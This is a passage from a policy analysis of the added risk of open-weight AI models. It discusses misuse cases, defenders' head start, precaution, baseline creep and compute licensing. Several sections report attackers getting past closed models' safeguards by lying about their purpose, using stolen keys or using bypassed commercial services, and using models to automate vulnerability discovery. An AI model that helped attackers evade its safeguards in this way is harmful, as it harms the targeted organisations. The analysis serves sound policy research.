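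Evidence from outside the developers' logs is therefore especially valuable, but scarce. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, studied attacks by hackers linked to the Chinese state. According to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, these groups mainly used open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3, and more than doubled their attacks after they began to delegate work to AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the increase could have other causes, such as new orders from the government. Still, the finding shows that investigators who start from the attacks can see a very different picture from those who start from a company's user accounts.

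Other outside evidence points towards closed models. The security company OALABS obtained a lone hacker's working files from a computer the hacker had broken into. Lawfare reports that the files showed the hacker had used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to attack at least 14 companies. Google found that Xanthorox, which criminals advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial services whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether tools sold on the dark web used open models, but Xanthorox, at least, did not depend on them alone.

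Transmit Security, a security vendor, cites a finding by its competitor CrowdStrike that users of criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT six and a half times as often as any other model. A plausible reason is that a hosted chatbot needs no powerful computer or installation. But people can mention ChatGPT without using it, and experienced attackers may not discuss their tools on forums.

| Case | Model | Open or closed | Source of the evidence |
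|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Claude | Closed | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Propaganda in the Central African Republic | Claude | Closed | Tip from outside investigators, then Anthropic's records |
| Phishing by Chinese-language accounts | ChatGPT; DeepSeek for planned automation | Closed and open | OpenAI's records |
| Attacks on at least 14 companies | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Closed | The hacker's own files |
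| Attacks by Chinese state-linked groups | Mainly DeepSeek and Kimi K3 | Open | Research by TeamT5 |
| Xanthorox | Commercial services | Closed | Google's investigation |

The incident record does not show that attackers use open models less than closed ones, but its bias is not evidence that they use them more. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that companies hosting open models could work with developers to monitor misuse. This could reduce some of the bias, leaving only use on private machines and general-purpose rented ones unmonitored.

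The cases involving closed models provide some evidence about *s*, the share of users whom a closed model's safeguards stop. Each successful attack shows that the safeguards failed at first, so an open model would have given that attacker less extra help than if the safeguards had been perfect. But a closed developer can intervene after the first failure. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign and banned the accounts over the following ten days. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no developer could have cut it off. A single value of *s* leaves out this later intervention because it counts each attacker as either stopped or free to continue.

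### The 2024 verdict on finding software flaws

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. They knew of no malicious user who had automated it with an open model. Attackers have since automated it with a closed model. According to Anthropic, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search security products for flaws around the clock. The group found several previously unknown flaws in one major product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a single month.

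There is less evidence for open models. The Lawfare article, also published as Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, says that these models speed up the work of expert attackers and help researchers find flaws, but cannot yet run a whole campaign on request. It also argues that the lone hacker could now automate just as much with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on the user's own machine. This is an informed opinion, but nobody has tested it by repeating the attacks.

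#### Do defenders still have better tools?

Kapoor and colleagues' verdict depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools. Open models still trail closed ones, but by less than before. In 2025 tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the gap was six to ten months. AISI later found that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on its cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

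The length of the gap between closed and open models matters because defenders need time to fix flaws found with the newest models. If a closed model revealed a flaw on the day of its release, and the owners of a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems installed the fix each month, 41 per cent of the systems would still be exposed after four months and 11 per cent after ten. An attacker who had to wait for an equally good open model would therefore find nearly four times as many targets with a four-month gap as with a ten-month gap.

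However, attackers do not always have to wait. In Anthropic's cases, spies, criminals and activists got useful work out of closed models by lying about their purpose or using stolen keys, so defenders had no head start against them on those models. The assumption of a head start holds better for the most capable models, which developers guard more closely. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and one criminal group failed to reach an unreleased Claude model after trying more than a dozen routes. This evidence comes from the company that runs the models, which could have missed something, but it is consistent with stronger safeguards making a difference.

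#### Has the balance shifted towards attackers?

Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By the autumn of 2026, this was the weaker assumption. Individuals were running campaigns that had previously required teams, and some attackers could alter their software faster than defenders could learn to recognise it. Kapoor and colleagues had also assumed that defenders would invest in the new tools, but many of the break-ins relied on unpatched equipment and stolen passwords.

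Misuse reports do not prove that attackers have gained more than defenders, because they describe successful attacks and almost none of the flaws that defenders found and repaired first. Anthropic argues that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the espionage campaign. To compare the two sides, researchers would need to know how many serious flaws each finds and how quickly owners repair them.

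"Low" was a defensible rating for early 2024, but it is no longer safe if the baseline is older software such as fuzzing tools. Open models now match closed models that attackers have already used to break into companies. The added risk over equally capable closed models is probably still modest for attackers who can get past the closed models' safeguards. It would be greater for a model as capable and as closely guarded as Mythos, because open release would give that capability to people the safeguards now stop. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

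## Whether weak evidence of added risk means low risk

Developers and legislators have to decide what to do about each new open model, often before anyone has good evidence of its dangers. They can take a low evidence rating to mean that the danger is small, or only that nobody has measured it.

Kapoor and colleagues did not equate a low grade with a low risk. "Incomplete assessments do not indicate that the analysis in prior studies is flawed," they wrote beneath their grades, only that those studies do not show added risk on their own. The term "marginal risk" makes the two easier to confuse, because "marginal" means "small" in everyday English. A commenter on the researchers' blog, AI Snake Oil, objected that it was naive to call the risk low. The researchers replied that the word referred to the comparison, not the size of the risk.

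### The case for precaution

Open release has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it, but a developer who holds a model back can still release it later. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when the model is probably safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring benefits worth 300 units a year for ten years. It has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless and a 10 per cent chance of also causing 2,000 units of harm a year, and one year of research would show which is true.

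| Choice | Result if harmless | Result if dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to recall it | +3,000 | −17,000 | +1,000 |
| Wait a year, then release only if harmless | +2,700 | 0 | +2,430 |
| Release now and recall it after a year if dangerous | +3,000 | −1,700 | +2,530 |

Releasing the model at once has a positive average result, but waiting is more than twice as good. If the developer could recall the model, releasing it at once would be slightly better than waiting. The case for delay in this example therefore depends on release being permanent and on the research producing a clear answer within a year. If the answer never comes, waiting only loses the benefits of releasing sooner.

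The precautionary side also has a reason not to wait for documented incidents. Counting incidents works for frequent harms, such as fake sexual images, but the count of pandemics started deliberately with a model's help would stay at zero until the first one, when it would be too late to prevent the damage. Researchers can test parts of the process but can't run a trial of a real attack. One such pandemic could kill more people than many years of frequent harms, so ranking harms by how well they are documented could give the most severe one the lowest priority.

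### The case for evidence before restriction

Restrictions on open release have drawbacks even if the feared harm never occurs. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a law making developers liable for whatever people generate with their models or altered versions of them. Open developers could do little to comply, because they cannot monitor or limit what users do. A requirement to watermark output creates a similar problem, because existing watermarks for language models do not survive fine-tuning.

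Restricting open models would also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents scientists from repeating earlier studies, and that safety filters block some legitimate experiments. For example, one study simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would suppress.

Another objection is that fear of an unmeasured catastrophe can justify almost any restriction. Nobody can prove that search engines or university biology courses will never contribute to a pandemic, and nobody can recall a published textbook. If the possibility of catastrophe were enough to justify a restriction, governments would also have to withdraw closed models whose safeguards people can get around.

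Restricting open models to reduce one extreme risk could also increase another, if an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum is right. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that open models can reduce the risk of people losing control of AI, because they let researchers outside the AI companies study a model's internal workings and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The essay concedes that open models might also speed up the development of more capable AI, and that the net effect depends on quantities that are hard to estimate.

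Kapoor and colleagues see missing evidence as a reason to do the research. They want governments to fund studies independent of model developers, and to consider further measures if those studies show a marginal risk large enough to warrant concern. This addresses the worry about unlimited precaution, but it leaves release as the default during the research, which is the harmful choice in the example above.

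The losses from restriction are also less certain than this side suggests. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the economic benefits of openness is "largely undocumented". Anyone who demands measurements of the risks should also demand measurements of the benefits.

### A guessed probability against a counted harm

The two sides' disagreement about severity and evidence is easier to see with numbers. All the figures in this example are invented. A harm's expected size is

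*expected harm per year = added probability per year × harm if it happens*.

Suppose that open image models lead to 20,000 more victims of fake sexual images a year, and that researchers have counted them well. To compare this harm with deaths, someone has to decide how bad it is for each victim. If 100 victims are as bad as one death, the total is equivalent to 200 deaths a year.

Suppose also that an open language model adds 1 in 5,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. This poorly evidenced risk then causes an expected 200 deaths a year (1,000,000 / 5,000), as many as the well-documented harm.

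| Guessed probability that open release adds each year | Expected deaths from biological attacks | Documented harm, in equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 in 500 | 2,000 | 200 |

If the guessed probability is off by a factor of ten, the biological harm is either a tenth of the documented harm or ten times as large, depending on the direction of the error. A 20% error in the count of victims would only move the figure for documented harm to between 160 and 240.

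Experience would do little to correct the guess. If the added risk were 1 in 500 a year, the chance of ten years without an attack that open models had made possible would be 98 per cent. At 1 in 50,000, it would be 99.98 per cent. Ten years without one are almost equally likely in both cases, so they would provide hardly any evidence about which risk is correct.

Analysts can estimate added risk in steps, which is better than picking a number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a scenario into separate quantities and uses historical rates, past cases and expert advice to estimate each one for a world without language models. The researchers then estimate how much the models change the result. To test whether an expert reviewer was reading the estimates critically, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a cybersecurity scenario before sending it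 to him.

Dividing the problem into separate estimates makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but errors multiply. If a probability is the product of three estimates and each is a little more than twice the true value, the result will be about ten times too high. The biological trials described earlier help estimate how much a model improves a beginner's work, but not how many people would attempt an attack.

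The comparison also depends on a value judgement. If someone thinks that ten cases of fake sexual imagery are as bad as one death, the documented harm rises from 200 to 2,000, and no experiment can show that this rate is wrong. So neither severity alone nor the quality of the evidence can establish whether biological weapons or NCII deserve more attention.

### When each model is compared with the last

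The reports of 2023 and 2024 mostly compared open models with closed models or older technology. Once there are many open models, a developer can compare a new one with those already available to download. Each release may then seem to add very little risk even as the total grows.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 successful attacks a year before any open model exists, and each new open model raises the number by 8 per cent. A reviewer approves any model that raises the risk by less than 10 per cent compared with the previous model.

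| Open model | Attacks a year | Increase over the previous model | Increase over a world without open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 108 | 8% | 8% |
| Fifth | 147 | 8% | 47% |
| Tenth | 216 | 8% | 116% |

All ten models pass, and the number of attacks more than doubles. A stricter limit might not help, because if the reviewer allowed only 5 per cent, a developer could release two models that each add about 4 per cent instead of one that adds 8 per cent. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that the number of developers matters. Ten companies that each add 1 per cent a month together add about 10 per cent a month.

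A commenter on the post offered a more extreme, hypothetical case about AI systems that could escape human control. In it, two developers working on such systems create an 86.4 per cent chance of disaster, and a third raises it to 89.3 per cent. The third developer's marginal risk is under three percentage points, although the total is plainly unacceptable.

More official publications have raised the same concern. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that does not notice the water around it slowly heating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies, calls it "risk creep" in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML,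 found that developers did not consistently state whether their baseline included existing AI models.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The model added little compared with open rivals that scored about as well on biology tests. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that on one of those tests, the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Near-expert answers to such questions were new compared with a world without language models, although a test score does not show how much they would help an attacker.

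Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls OpenAI's comparison a "moving target" and objects that no outside body oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

#### Competitors as a baseline

AI companies have written similar comparisons into their safety frameworks, which set out when they will apply safeguards. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than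 the competitor's and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. Williams and colleagues reply that attackers may not know about the more dangerous model, may find it hard to switch to (they give open models as an example), or may gain from using two models together. If any of these applies, relaxing the safeguards on a familiar closed model would increase the risk even though an equally capable open model already exists.

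They also use a legal analogy in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that its negligence made no difference, since the other four would have caused the disease anyway. Although the marginal harm from each mine is zero, the companies together caused the worker's death, and some courts would hold all five liable.

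#### Replies to the objection

A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would show the growing total, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. In the table, if a developer refused to release another model equal to the tenth, the number of attacks would still be 216. The refusal would have drawbacks and no benefit unless it persuaded other developers to hold back too.

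Better defences could also keep the total from growing. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that marginal risk could stay low as models improve if society becomes more resilient. In the example, defenders would have to stop an extra 7.4 per cent of attacks after each release to keep the number at 100. This answers the concern about a growing total only if someone checks that defences are improving that fast.

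The objection also does not apply to every use of marginal risk, since a comparison with the technology that existed before open models would show the whole increase. Governments need that figure to judge whether the risk has become too high and whether all developers should face tighter rules. Developers who compare their models only with existing ones do not provide it, because that comparison shows only what one developer's decision would change.

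Even a well-chosen baseline can go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a comparison at release does not show how much harm a model will do later, because users may fine-tune it further. It advises developers to retest a model after any important change to its training, tools or form of release.

### Licensing by training compute

One proposal in 2023 was to require a licence for models trained with a very large amount of computing. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, gives regulators a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The European Union's AI Act used a similar measure and, as Bommasani and colleagues understood it in December 2023, exempted open models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations.

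Bommasani and colleagues called such licensing "mismatched" to NCII and CSAM, the harms with the best evidence, because image generators take so little compute to train. A compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary developers would also exempt these generators. A government could therefore cite the documented harms to justify heavy burdens on open developers without helping the victims.

Those who favor precaution can answer that licensing was meant for other harms. Seger and colleagues were concerned with highly capable models that might enable extreme harm, and they listed licensing, liability and fines among the measures governments could use when the stakes are high enough. A licensing rule that fails to stop fake sexual images could still prevent the release of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

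This is a good defence of the proposal, but not of a policy consisting only of that proposal. For NCII and CSAM, Bommasani and colleagues left open whether acting through the platforms that share models and images would be more effective, and suggested more resources for organisations such as NCMEC.

The mismatch also affects extreme risks to some extent. Seger and colleagues left specialised tools outside their report's scope but urged similar care in releasing them, because even tools that are not especially advanced could help people develop weapons. A compute threshold could miss a small biological design tool for the same reason it misses Stable Diffusion. For biological risk, Bommasani and colleagues point to screening customers who buy synthetic DNA, a control that works whatever software the buyer has used.

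### Who wrote the reports

Four of the GovAI report's authors also contributed to other work in this debate.

| GovAI co-author | Other paper graded by Kapoor and colleagues | Role in the IST report |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Seger | – | Contributor |
| Aviv Ovadya | Voice cloning, with Jess Whittlestone | Contributor |
| Julian Hazell | Spear-phishing | – |
| Markus Anderljung | – | Contributor |

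The GovAI report was itself the graded paper on cyberattacks, so its authors contributed to three of the seven papers in the review. GovAI and IST both found greater risk with wider access, but their findings are therefore not independent. Both reports also say that being named does not imply endorsement of everything in them, so some contributors may have disagreed with the conclusions.

The other side had more obvious interests. The review by Kapoor and colleagues had 25 authors, including Joelle Pineau of Meta, which released the Llama models, and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Peter Cihon worked for GitHub, a site where developers share code. Others came from EleutherAI, which makes open models, and from the Open Source Initiative and Mozilla AI. Restrictions on open release could hurt several of these organisations.

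The two lead authors were academics at Princeton and Stanford, and the paper states that its views are not necessarily those of their employers. Readers can check its grades against the seven studies, so the affiliations are a better reason to examine the judgements that readers cannot easily check, such as which studies to grade.

The two groups had ties to each other. Seger and colleagues thanked Cihon and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI for comments, and both later co-wrote the Stanford–Princeton review. Kapoor and colleagues thanked Helen Toner of CSET. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped pay for both the Stanford–Princeton review and Brammer's report.

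### The Carnegie statement of July 2024

In April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research organisation, brought people from both sides together in Bellagio, Italy. Eighteen of them signed the resulting statement, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), published on 23 July. It sets out seven points of emerging agreement and seventeen open questions. The signatories presented the points as a guide for discussion that did not commit them or their employers to act.

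The signers accepted that open and closed models both have legitimate roles and will continue to coexist. They also agreed that some models, especially future ones, could be dangerous enough to justify more restrictive release. For such models they recommended "precautionary friction", such as releasing a model in stages or giving selected outsiders limited access before deciding whether to publish the weights.

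In the statement, each side accepted part of the other's argument. They agreed that decisions about release should be based on marginal risk and marginal benefit, as the Stanford–Princeton group wanted. They also supported holding back some models before anyone has shown that they cause harm, as GovAI wanted. They described the remaining choice as a value judgement that depends partly on how much risk and uncertainty decision-makers will accept.

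The signers found no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. They called this judgement tentative and described small models, especially those intended to cause harm, as a "known but neglected problem". But they extended the judgement to any "prominent or popular" model, which is harder to accept for Stable Diffusion because Thiel and colleagues had, a year earlier, linked most of the AI-generated CSAM they found to that model. The judgement could still be right if the model's benefits outweighed that harm, but the signers did not compare the two in their statement.

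The signers included people connected with all five groups whose reports began this debate. Seger had led the GovAI report and contributed to IST's. Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron had co-written the review by Kapoor and colleagues. Toner of CSET and Brodi Kotila of RAND also signed, as did people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face.

Bateman and colleagues did not agree on how to choose a baseline for measuring added risk, and listed it as a subject for research. They also disagreed about whether better tests would ever settle the hardest decisions. Some hoped that tests could show how close a model was to a dangerous level. Others expected people to keep arguing about where that level lies, and to fall back on simpler rules such as the precautionary principle, which calls for action against possible great harm before science has fully established the cause. The group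 warned that parties with an interest in delay could exploit gaps in the evidence, as they had over tobacco and greenhouse gases. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* reported that there was still no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly.
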